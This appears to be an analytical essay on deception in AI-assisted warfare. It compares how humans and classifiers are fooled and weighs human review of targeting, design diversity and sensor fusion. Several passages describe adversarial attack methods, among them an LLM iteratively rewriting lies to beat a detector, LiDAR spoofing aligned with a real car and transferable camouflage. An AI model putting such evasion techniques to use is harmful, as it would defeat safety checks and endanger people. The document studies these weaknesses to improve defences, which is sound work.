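People have less of an advantage over classifiers when the input is language. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average person detects lies barely better than chance, while trained classifiers average about 74 per cent accuracy. An agency that reads thousands of informants' reports would seem to do better with a classifier.

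In the same paper, Pfründer and colleagues trained a classifier to tell true personal stories from invented ones, then selected stories it had classified correctly with at least 80 per cent confidence. People and a language model, Llama 3.3, rewrote these stories to reverse the classification. Each attacker had up to ten tries and saw the classifier's score after every one. The classifier still caught 47 per cent of the lies rewritten by people, but 9 per cent of those rewritten by the language model. The model needed only 2.4 tries on average to reach its best result.

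So an observer that scores better on a test can still be less reliable once an opponent has practised against it. The 9 per cent figure doesn't measure how people would have judged the same rewritten lies, and they might have missed most of them too. The attacker clearly gained a score to work against. A human interrogator doesn't display a running percentage of how convinced they are, and would probably become suspicious on hearing the tenth version of a story.

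### Deception in war

Military history offers much more evidence about people. Barton Whaley's *Stratagem* (1969), the classic study of military deception, compiled cases of surprise and deception since 1914 and found that attackers who used deception usually achieved surprise. Lieutenant Colonel Hampton Conley, an American officer, reviewed examples from biblical times onwards and also concluded that most deception operations succeed. Both probably overstate the success rate, because a feint that nobody noticed is less likely to be recorded than one that worked. Even with a generous allowance for this bias, supporters of reliance on autonomy have a strong point, because commanders with staffs, spies and time to think have repeatedly believed what the enemy wanted them to believe.

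Whaley's successes were mostly whole operations, however, and some were very expensive. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies used double agents, dummy landing craft and the radio traffic of an imaginary army to persuade Germany that the main attack would come at Calais. The deception worked for weeks after the real landing, but the Allies could hardly have repeated it a month later on the same victims. A printed pattern that fools a classifier costs far less and is much easier to reuse.

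Smaller deceptions can be cheap and still fool people repeatedly. In August 2022 the Washington Post reported that wooden replicas of American HIMARS rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles within a few weeks. Russian drone crews filmed the replicas and passed on their locations as if the launchers were real.

*Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes a deception that took even fewer resources. On the night of 5 January 2025, Édouard Maurin was in a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk. The Ukrainians knew that the Russians were listening to their radio but did not know who held a trench at nearby Kotlyne, which their own men were due to occupy the next day. Maurin radioed for help, pretending to be in the trench. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers leaving a bunker to search the trench, along with an unarmed third person,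 apparently a prisoner. This revealed that the Russians held the position. Maurin says that his side later used similar pretences to cover the evacuation of survivors.

The Russians at Kotlyne reasonably went to check a report that might have been true, and the check gave them away. A machine monitoring the same radio traffic would have had no better grounds for ignoring the call, and if it had sent a drone to look, it would have revealed much the same thing. The episode rests on Maurin's account alone, and he has since founded a company that makes decoys, but it illustrates a general difficulty in using military history to compare people with classifiers. Many successful deceptions forge or withhold information, which works on any observer, human or machine.

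The decoy drones that Russia sends into Ukraine belong largely in this category. Maurin describes two types, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Each carries a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar waves so strongly that a small, unarmed drone looks much like an armed Shahed. Maurin cites media reports that decoys made up half of the swarms. The radar echo is real, so a crew that fires at it hasn't misread its screen. The crew may even suspect a decoy and fire anyway, because letting an armed drone through would be worse.

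The cost of being deceived in this way depends more on the defender's weapons than on anyone's judgement. Fifty decoys at $10,000 each, the most Maurin says they cost, would cost the attacker $500,000. If the defender fires one $500,000 missile at each decoy, it spends $25 million. If it uses Ukraine's $2,500 Sting interceptors instead, it spends $125,000, a quarter of what the attacker paid, without being any better at recognising decoys.

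Maurin wants deception to target automated classification as well as enemy commanders, though he says its effect on classifiers is proposed rather than observed. He expects a false signature to work best the first time software encounters it, because software trained on confirmed fakes could learn to label them.

Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a test in which people deceived a machine. Engineers working for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent six days refining a system that detected approaching people, using Marines walking about as examples. Then they put it in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected. All eight succeeded, because the system had learned to recognise people walking. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two giggled as they approached under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree.

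Almost any human sentry would have noticed the box. The Marines needed almost no equipment and no access to the software's internal numbers, only a week's familiarity with how it had been trained. The detector is several years old, and a current vision-language model might well flag a moving cardboard box. Eight attempts in one exercise are also too few to establish a success rate. Still, an untrained observer would have been enough at the traffic circle, whereas even a better observer with the same information would have been little help at Kotlyne.

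### Whether people are the weakest part

In *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, published by the Atlantic Council think tank, Kunertova (2026) compares people with the data, algorithms and computing power that make up an AI system and concludes that "the human remains the most vulnerable element of AI". People fall for phishing emails and impersonators, bring biases to what they read, and lose skills as they hand more work to machines. An enemy who wants to corrupt a targeting system may find it easier to trick an administrator into revealing a password than to calculate a pattern of pixels that fools the classifier.

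That is plausible, although it rests on desk research, expert interviews and a workshop rather than measured success rates. It also supports autonomy less than it first appears to. An autonomous weapon still depends on the administrator with the password and on the people who label its training pictures and install its updates. Removing the operator who looks at the target removes one person the enemy could deceive, but the others can still be phished. If the enemy gets in through one of them, there is also one fewer person who might notice the weapon behaving oddly.

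The opposing claim, that altered pictures fool machines more than people, is narrower and better measured. Veerabadran and colleagues mainly found that people and machines share a sensitivity to such alterations, but they also write that these "affect the identification of image class far more in machines than in humans". The experiments mostly support this claim when a person has a few seconds to look at a picture. They give much less reason to think that people resist deception when they have only a glance, and none when they receive a forged report. A supporter of human control can therefore use the experiments to claim that people have an advantage in recognising objects, but not in judging whether an intercepted order is genuine.

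### One decoy, 100 operators and 100 copies

Suppose an enemy shows decoy vehicles to 100 human operators and to 100 drones that all run the same model. Testers try many decoy designs and find that people and drones are each fooled 30 per cent of the time. Most experiments would measure them as equally easy to deceive.

But the errors could be distributed very differently. Any one design might fool about 30 of the operators, because they differ in eyesight, experience and attention. The drones are copies and might all react alike, so that three designs in ten fool every drone and the other seven fool none.

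Now suppose the enemy captures one drone and tries ten designs on it in private. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97 per cent. If one does, he builds only that design, and it fools the other 99 drones as well. If he captures an operator instead, the prisoner may fall for about three of the ten designs, but that is weak evidence about anyone else. To find the design that works best on people, he would have to test each one on many of them. If he manages this and the best design fools 45 per cent of people, his success rate rises from 30 per cent to 45 per cent against people and to an average of about 97 per cent against drones.

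These numbers are invented, and the gap between them depends on the copies receiving nearly the same input and the operators judging for themselves. Operators who share a briefing, a manual and a radio channel can all make the same mistake, and a commander who believes a false report can send them all to the wrong place with a single order, which is how the Normandy deception worked. An army that passes one false report down the chain of command has some of the weaknesses of 100 identical drones.

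When the operators judge separately, the 55 who recognise the best decoy can warn the 45 who don't. Someone will probably report that the tank is made of wood, though others may not listen. A decoy that fools one of 100 identical drones fools them all, so none of them can warn the others. Identical drones are easier to correct afterwards, because one software change can protect all 100, whereas every new operator has to learn about the wooden tank. But somebody has to discover the mistake first, and 100 drones reporting the same tank would look like very good confirmation that it was real.

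## Whether human review catches errors an enemy has induced

Human review usually means judging a machine's report of a scene, but most experiments on altered pictures tested people judging the scene for themselves. An operator reviewing a targeting system's output may see only a label, a confidence score and the picture that produced them, whereas an operator standing in the field can see that a tank is wooden.

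Review can catch an enemy-induced error only if four conditions hold:

- The reviewer has independent information, meaning something that the same trick has not also corrupted.
- The reviewer has time to look at it.
- The reviewer has the skill to recognise what it shows.
- The reviewer is willing to refuse the machine's recommendation and has the authority to do so.

If each of the four conditions holds in 90 per cent of cases and the conditions fail independently, all four hold together in only about 66 per cent of cases (0.9^4). In practice the conditions tend to fail together, so review that works well on a quiet day may work badly during an attack.

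If the software has misread a genuine picture, a human reviewer may catch the error just by looking at the picture, but the reviewer needs another source of information if the enemy has forged the picture or built a convincing dummy.

### Radiologists and altered mammograms

Few researchers have tested people together with machines under attack. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, screened 9,275 papers on adversarial examples and found only nine that dealt meaningfully with human factors such as trust.

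The closest direct test of human review comes from medicine. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) trained a model to detect breast cancer in mammograms. They used other networks to alter the images, removing cancerous tissue from some and adding it to others. The model had classified 363 of the original images correctly, and the alterations changed its diagnosis for 251 of these (69.1 per cent). The diagnosis changed for 42 of the 44 images with cancerous tissue removed and 209 of the 319 with it added.

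Five breast-imaging radiologists then looked at 436 images, half of them altered, and marked each as real, fake or unsure. Each recognised between 29 and 71 per cent of the fakes. The most successful radiologist also recognised 94 per cent of the real images, but two others recognised fewer than two-thirds. Taking longer did not clearly help. The most successful radiologist was the fastest, finishing in 51 minutes, while the slowest took 136 minutes and caught 44 per cent of the fakes.

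The radiologists next studied 100 pairs of original and altered images, then tried a new set. Two caught more fakes than before, two did about as well and one did much worse. One of the two who improved now caught 65 per cent of the fakes but recognised only 49 per cent of the real images as real. If an attacker had altered 10 of a hospital's 1,000 images, that radiologist would catch six or seven and raise about 500 false alarms.

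This test was hard partly because the alterations changed what the image showed. Zhou and colleagues expect experts to cope better with the more familiar attack, which adds faint noise, because the picture looks unchanged and so conflicts with the machine's wrong answer. The radiologists also had no medical histories or earlier scans for comparison. But the researchers had asked them to look for fakes, which made the test easier. A military reviewer is more likely to be wondering whether the object is a tank than whether someone has forged the picture.

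The radiologists did not make a diagnosis or see the model's answer, so the study can't show how often they would have approved a false one. It is best read as a measure of how well experts detect a forgery when they have only the forged image.

### People who receive wrong advice

A reviewer who sees the machine's answer first may be less inclined to look for another. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. It can lead people to accept a wrong recommendation, or to overlook a danger because no alarm has sounded. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject good advice because a machine gave it.

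*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right or wrong.

People changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. For advice from an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent among people who knew least about the technology, 25 per cent among those who knew a moderate amount and 16 per cent among those who knew most. Trust seems to rise with a moderate amount of knowledge, then fall as people know more. These rates don't measure automation bias directly, though, because some people changed a wrong answer to a right one. Participants also had good reason to take advice,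 because they could barely tell the aircraft apart. They got an average of 2.65 out of five practice rounds right, when guessing would give 2.5.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the question, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. Those rates include trials in which the AI was right; for trials with wrong advice alone, the researchers' statistical model estimates 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

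The same paper reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials, about as often as the public. That figure is probably too high, because it counts anyone who kept their first answer as having rejected the advice, and it seems to include cadets who already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. It covers 516 trials, which is close to the expected number of all easy trials with AI advice. Each of the 236 cadets had five easy rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved an AI, so one would expect about 236 × 5 × 4/9 = 524 such trials.

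The cadets' results are encouraging for human review. They suggest that people with some skill and a picture they can check will usually resist bad advice. But the bad advice came at random, while an enemy would try to cause errors where the picture is also misleading. The cadets were also more willing to change their answers when told that the adviser had been extensively tested. That makes sense for ordinary errors, but an exploit can defeat a system with an excellent test record.

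A long run of good performance by an AI may make reviewers less likely to catch its errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. Fan and colleagues simulated users whose trust rose and fell with an AI's performance, and found that attacking more often was not always more effective. Users who saw repeated mistakes stopped relying on the AI, so a few well-timed attacks could influence more decisions. Real reviewers may behave differently, but the simulation suggests that an enemy could benefit from saving an exploit until trust is high.

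### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The crews had to judge a machine's report under pressure, as a reviewer would if an enemy were deceiving the system. The incidents don't show how easily a trained classifier can be fooled, because no enemy induced these errors and Patriot runs on rules that engineers wrote.

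Patriot can operate in semi-automatic mode, where a person must authorise each shot, or in automatic mode, where the system fires unless a person stops it. The risks of automatic mode were apparent in the 1991 Gulf War, when stray signals produced false targets and units switched to manual firing, according to the Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*.

The Army nevertheless left that war with great confidence in automatic mode, the engineering psychologist John Hawley recalls in *Patriot Wars* (2017), which draws on his more than 35 years of work with the system. He had warned about the dangers of relying on its automation in a 1992 paper. The Army then reduced crews' training and experience. Officers had also spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft, according to an Army briefing quoted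 in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's radar screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery's crew. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but got no reply. The crew fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

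The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, reports that the crew had about one minute to decide. ARI gives less than ten seconds, but the inquiry had access to witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, so its figure is more credible.

The battery's crew had little information that could have corrected the mistake. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to cover many types from around the world, and the Tornado's descent happened to match them. The equipment on the Tornado that should have answered the battery's identification query had probably lost power without alerting the airmen. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler identification code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so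 its crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture.

Training also made a refusal less likely. The inquiry reported that Patriot crews were trained to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), American investigators concluded that the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and within the rules.

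Commanders responded by putting launchers on standby. The batteries could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone had taken a second look and readied the launchers.

This safeguard failed on 2 April, when two US Navy F/A-18s returning to their carrier passed near Karbala in central Iraq. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, based on the military's own summary, a Patriot battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and told the air-defence command centre, which also marked it as a missile. Another battery reported a missile seconds later. Each report made the others look more credible, and operators at all three sites grew more confident that the jet was a missile.

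Hawley attributes the false missile track to radar interference. He writes that the officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order allowed the first available launcher to fire. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist, found the F/A-18 and destroyed it. An Army board later recommended reprimanding the officer because he had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thinks this was unfair, and that the evidence looked clear only in hindsight.

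The second look gave the officer more time but no reliable independent information. Although two batteries had reported a missile, they used the same kind of system and could make the same mistake. He also had to remember, under pressure, what "ready" would do in that mode.

Enemy missiles were far rarer than friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot was protecting, against about 41,000 coalition flights. Patriot engaged all nine and intercepted at least eight. It also mistakenly fired on two friendly aircraft, which is only about one for every 20,500 flights but two of the 11 targets it fired at.

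After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. They fired no more missiles in that campaign, and luckily Iraq launched no more for them to stop. The Army also began teaching crews to question the system's classifications, but Hawley reports that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events departed from the test script. He concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice. He still supports a high level of automation against missile attacks too large for people to handle.

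Making crews more willing to overrule the machine would not always help. Kahn and colleagues write that when the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that answer. The Patriot crews made the opposite mistake by trusting a wrong report, so both needed better ways to tell right reports from wrong ones.

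### Review of targets in Gaza and Iran

Much less public evidence is available for the recent wars in Gaza and Iran, where armed forces used AI to help find targets on a large scale. In Gaza, Israel used the AI systems Gospel and Lavender to recommend targets and search databases of suspected combatants. Early reports claimed that officers had only seconds to check Lavender's suggestions. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think those reports were probably wrong. They say Lavender's use reflected how much confidence commanders required before accepting a target.

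Neither account fully records how long reviewers spent, what other evidence they saw or how often they refused. But if commanders had set a low standard, a careful reviewer could apply it correctly and still approve many wrong targets, even with more time for each review.

There is better evidence that AI sped up targeting in the 2026 Iran war than that it contributed to any particular mistake. Maven reportedly gave commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people in an American corps had used Maven before the war to match the performance of a 2003 targeting cell of more than 2,000. Cutting staff this much saves a lot of work, but it may also leave fewer people who could notice that something is wrong.

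The pace of strikes does not prove that review was hasty. One team checking the first day's 1,000 targets one after another would have had about 86 seconds for each, but twenty teams working in parallel would have had about 29 minutes. Planners could also have checked many of the targets before the war began.

ARI says the campaign produced documented targeting errors, and cites a letter of 11 March 2026 in which senators questioned Hegseth about the bombing of a school and civilian casualties. But ARI offers no evidence that Maven or Claude selected the school, or that a reviewer approved the strike because of their output. An outdated map or an analyst's mistake could have led to the same result. AI's responsibility for the strike is therefore an allegation. None of these accounts describes an enemy deliberately fooling the software.

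### Reviewing 1,000 nominated targets

Suppose a targeting system nominates 1,000 targets, of which 900 are real and 100 are errors induced by the enemy. One reviewer can compare each nomination with a second source, such as a different sensor, and catches 90 of the errors. Another sees only the images the software used and catches 30. Each also wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the real targets, or 45.

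| Type of review | Real targets struck | Wrong targets struck | Wrong targets as a share of all strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 100 | 10.0% |
| With a second source | 855 | 10 | 1.2% |
| Same image only | 855 | 70 | 7.6% |

A human reviewer who sees the same image as the system leaves seven times as many wrong strikes as a reviewer who has a second source. The reviewer with the same image also rejects three real targets for every two errors caught, compared with one for every two when the reviewer has a second source.

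Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong strike does. If a wrong strike does more than one and a half times as much harm as sparing a real target, even the weaker review is worth having, leaving aside the time it takes. A strike that kills civilians would easily exceed that threshold. Against a swarm of armed and decoy drones, where sparing a real target is the worse mistake, both kinds of review could do more harm than they prevent.

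Review also looks much less useful before an attack begins. If only one nomination in 1,000 is wrong, the reviewer with a second source will usually catch it but will also reject about 50 real targets. Commanders who see that many mistaken objections for every correct one may tell the reviewer to object less, and the reviewer would then catch fewer of the errors the enemy induces once the attack begins.

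An enemy can also defeat review without fooling the reviewer. Suppose the reviewer with a second source can check 1,000 nominations a day, and the enemy puts out enough cheap decoys to add 2,000 false ones. There are now 900 real targets among 3,000 nominations, and the commander has three poor choices:

- The reviewer checks 1,000 at random and the commander approves the rest unchecked. The force strikes 885 real targets and 1,470 false ones.
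- The reviewer glances at all 3,000 images without using the second source. The force strikes 855 real targets and 1,470 false ones.
- The reviewer checks 1,000 at random and the force strikes nothing unchecked. It hits only 285 real targets and 70 false ones, so 615 real targets escape.

The first two choices waste many weapons and may kill the wrong people. The third leads to few wrong strikes, but the decoys still protect most of the enemy's real forces. More reviewers or a faster second source would help. Software could also decide which nominations to check first, but the enemy might find a way to exploit that software too.

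These figures depend on the second source still being reliable. If the enemy adds a heater and a radio transmitter to each dummy tank, a thermal camera and a signals receiver may both confirm the false target. The reviewer with two sources may then do little better than the one with only the image.

### The proposed five-second minimum

ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that could not tolerate any delay would be exempt. ARI bases the number partly on a laboratory study of how long drivers of automated cars need to understand the traffic around them. It concludes that people need about three seconds to understand even the basics of a situation, and that extra time brings little benefit after about seven.

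A minimum review time would have some value. Fan and colleagues cite research in which longer decision times let people verify an AI's suggestions and improved their accuracy, while tight deadlines made them more likely to follow the AI. Many planned strikes could also accommodate the delay, since five seconds for each of 1,000 targets comes to about 83 minutes of one reviewer's time. The rule would also make fully autonomous attack an exception that someone would have to justify each time.

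However, the driving study is weak support for the specific minimum proposed, because a driver can look at the real road, while a reviewer may have only the image that fooled the machine. The Tornado case, which ARI uses to argue for the rule, is also a poor fit. The Patriot crew had about a minute, 12 times the proposed minimum, but lacked the identification code and the wider air picture. Patriot might also be exempt from the rule as a defensive system.

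ARI accepts that time alone is not enough, and also calls for training, displays that explain the machine's recommendations, and commanders who encourage operators to question them. But the explanation also comes from the machine. If the enemy has forged the image, the explanation may accurately describe how the software reached its answer and still lead the reviewer to the same wrong conclusion.

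A rule could instead require confirmation from a different kind of source and set no time limit for getting it. That would be harder to write into law and much slower in some cases. Neither rule would work for a drone that has lost contact with its operator, because nobody could review the target however long the drone waited.

Waiting gives a reviewer more evidence when the scene is changing. The British inquiry concluded that if the Patriot crew had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A painted decoy in a field will look the same five seconds later, so the reviewer needs to get a view of it from another angle.

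## Whether differently built systems fail on different inputs

A reviewer with a second source catches far more induced errors than one who sees only the image that fooled the software, and the second source can be a machine. A drone could carry two classifiers from different makers, or a camera and a radar, and treat any disagreement between them as a warning. A force could also divide its drones among several models so that no single exploit defeats them all. More copies of one classifier would add redundancy but not design diversity. Both plans assume that differently built systems fail on different inputs, an assumption software engineers were already testing in the 1980s.

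### N-version programming

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately from one specification. The versions run on the same inputs, and a voter compares their outputs and accepts the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, two that each fail on 1 input in 1,000 would fail together on only 1 in a million.

The classic test of this assumption is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

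Each version was right more than 99 per cent of the time, and six never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

Students at different universities had made the same mistakes. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, using the angle at one of them. The angle is 0 or 180 degrees if they do, and more than one student forgot about 180. This caused one version to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every input where the second did. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs.

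Supporters of N-version programming disputed the findings, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The experiment was limited to one short program, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded that the method may be less reliable than the independence theory predicts, not that it never works.

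Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). The 48 versions that passed the entry tests came from several companies' models and used three programming languages. They failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 predicted if their failures were independent. The most common mistake was again geometric. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contains them.

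Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 per million inputs for a single version to 131 across the 17,296 possible groups of three. But the benefit was nearly all or nothing. About 68 per cent of the groups never failed, and the rest averaged about 416 failures, close to the worst group's 419. Voting removed mistakes that only one member made but not those that two members shared.

Cost used to be a major obstacle to building several versions of a program, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), because N versions cost about N times as much as one. AI has made extra versions of ordinary software much cheaper, but a differently trained classifier may still need its own pictures, labels and field tests.

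### How difficult inputs link failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why teams that never communicate can still produce programs that fail together. Some inputs are harder than others. For each input *x*, let *θ*(*x*) be the share of all the versions teams might write that would fail on it. The average of *θ* over all inputs is *p*, the average failure rate of a single version. Two separately written versions both fail on input *x* with probability *θ*(*x*)², so their overall rate of joint failure is

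P(both fail) = E[*θ*²] = *p*² + Var(*θ*)

The first term, *p*², is the rate expected if the systems failed independently. The second is the variance of difficulty across inputs, which is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose two versions each fail 1 per cent of the time. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.01², or 1 input in 10,000. Now suppose that all the failures occur on a difficult 2 per cent of inputs, where each version fails half the time. Each still fails 1 per cent of the time overall, but both fail on 0.02 × 0.5² = 0.005 of inputs, or 1 in 200. An enemy who knows which inputs are difficult can present only those, and both versions then fail 1 time in 4. Adding the second version only halves this enemy's success rate, though it would make failure a hundred times rarer if failures were independent.

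Adding a third version and taking a majority vote would not help, because at least two of the three would fail on those inputs half the time, as often as one version alone. If each version failed on 60 per cent of the difficult inputs, a vote of three would fail on 65 per cent of them, and a vote of more versions would fail on even more. Eckhardt and Lee also worked through a milder case in which most inputs cause no version to fail. Using five versions in that case reduced failures about a hundredfold. If the versions had failed independently, the reduction would have been more than 100,000-fold.

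The formula assumes that both versions come from the same pool of teams and methods. If two methods *A* and *B* find different inputs difficult, the joint failure rate becomes

P(both fail) = *p*<sub>A</sub>*p*<sub>B</sub> + Cov(*θ*<sub>A</sub>, *θ*<sub>B</sub>)

When inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and joint failures are rarer than they would be if the methods failed independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) credits this more hopeful theory to Littlewood and Miller. The theory is the best theoretical support for design diversity, and it suggests that a buyer should care more about how different the methods are than about the number of versions.

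Proving that two versions are different enough is harder. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at the very high reliability that life-critical systems need. By the rule of thumb used earlier for test scores, even showing that joint failures are rarer than 1 in a million takes about three million tests with no joint failure, and the result would still apply only to ordinary inputs.

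### Why exploits transfer between classifiers

Separately built classifiers are often trained on similar pictures, even though they share no written specification. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) argues that classifiers learn faint patterns that help predict the labels, and that a small change to the picture can reverse these patterns. Classifiers trained on similar pictures tend to learn the same patterns, so a change that fools one can fool another.

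The simplified turtle classifier with 10,000 pixels shows how this could work. An attacker who changed every pixel by 0.01 in the right direction lowered its score by 1. Suppose a second classifier has weights of the same size, and three-quarters of them have the same sign as the first classifier's. The same changes would lower its score by 0.5, because 7,500 pixels would push it down and 2,500 would push it up. If only half the signs matched, the effects would cancel out.

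How well attacks transfer between models varies greatly from one experiment to another. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection*, Yu, Xu and Ghamisi (2026) attacked models that compare two satellite images of a place and map what has changed. Attacks designed with full knowledge of a model could severely corrupt its maps, but the same attacks were considerably weaker against other models.

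Attackers can design an attack to transfer between models. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes vehicle patterns that were designed on two quite different detectors and lowered the detection scores of other detectors by at least 47.1 per cent. An enemy who knows that a drone uses several models can likewise search for an exploit using all of them or close substitutes. Fooling more models at once may require a larger or more visible change, so using different models can make the attack harder without preventing it.

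Adversarial training can also help the attacker. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that attacks designed on adversarially trained models transfer to other models better than those designed on ordinary ones, even between different kinds of network. This fits the earlier finding that alterations designed on adversarially trained classifiers also changed people's answers. An enemy that obtains one of a force's adversarially trained models may therefore have a better tool for attacking its other models.

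Changing the training method may provide more protection than changing the maker. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) compared classifiers trained on labelled pictures with models trained in other ways, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture. Exploits hardly transferred between models trained by different methods. Such differences in training could make the covariance negative, but the experiments used a standard set of tiny pictures, so the result may not hold for military sensors.

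### Cameras, lasers and radar

Systems that use different sensors should differ more in which inputs they fail on, since paint that confuses a camera doesn't change how long a laser pulse takes to return. Most of the evidence comes from research on self-driving cars, which often combine cameras with LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (2020) found that combining the two made object detection more accurate and more robust to attacks on the data from only one sensor.

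But attacking one sensor can be enough to fool a system that combines several. In *Sensor Adversarial Traits*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2021) fooled such a system through its camera images alone. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2023) made a car undetectable by adding a few false laser points above it, without changing the camera image.

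*Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) compares a simple attack with one that takes account of both the camera and the LiDAR. An attacker can shine a laser into a LiDAR sensor to make it register points where there is nothing. In simulation, the simple attack faked a car this way without regard to the camera. It fooled most of the camera-LiDAR systems less than 5 per cent of the time, because the camera showed no car there.

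They then placed the false points in line with a real car but at a different distance. A single camera can detect a car in that direction but can't measure its distance, so it seems to confirm the false points. This attack worked on all eight systems tested, five of which combined a camera with LiDAR. For nearly every car between 15 and 40 metres away, at least one arrangement of false points succeeded. The attacker had to know roughly where the real car was but didn't need to know anything about the software.

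Combined systems can also depend too heavily on one sensor. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five systems that use a camera and radar. Strong vertical blur in the camera image cut the accuracy scores of the two object detectors among them by about a quarter, while deleting 70 per cent of the radar points cut the scores by only about 3 per cent. Losing radar data had little effect because the detectors made little use of it, which also meant that radar could do little to correct the camera. An attack tailored to one detector might do more damage than these general disturbances.

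A network that combines two sensors may behave more like a single channel with two inputs than like two independent channels. Drawing a separate conclusion from each sensor and comparing them would be a better check, but the false car at the wrong distance would still pass if the comparison covered only direction. People can serve as another channel, but *VFACamou* (2026) describes military camouflage designed to fool both a drone's detector and human observers.

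### Language models that make the same mistakes

Military staff who use language models could easily add diversity by asking several models the same question. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random choice.

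Models from the same company agreed on more errors, as did models with the same base architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. One model from Google and another from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. Shared errors don't prove shared origins, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, but they are a problem for voting whatever their cause.

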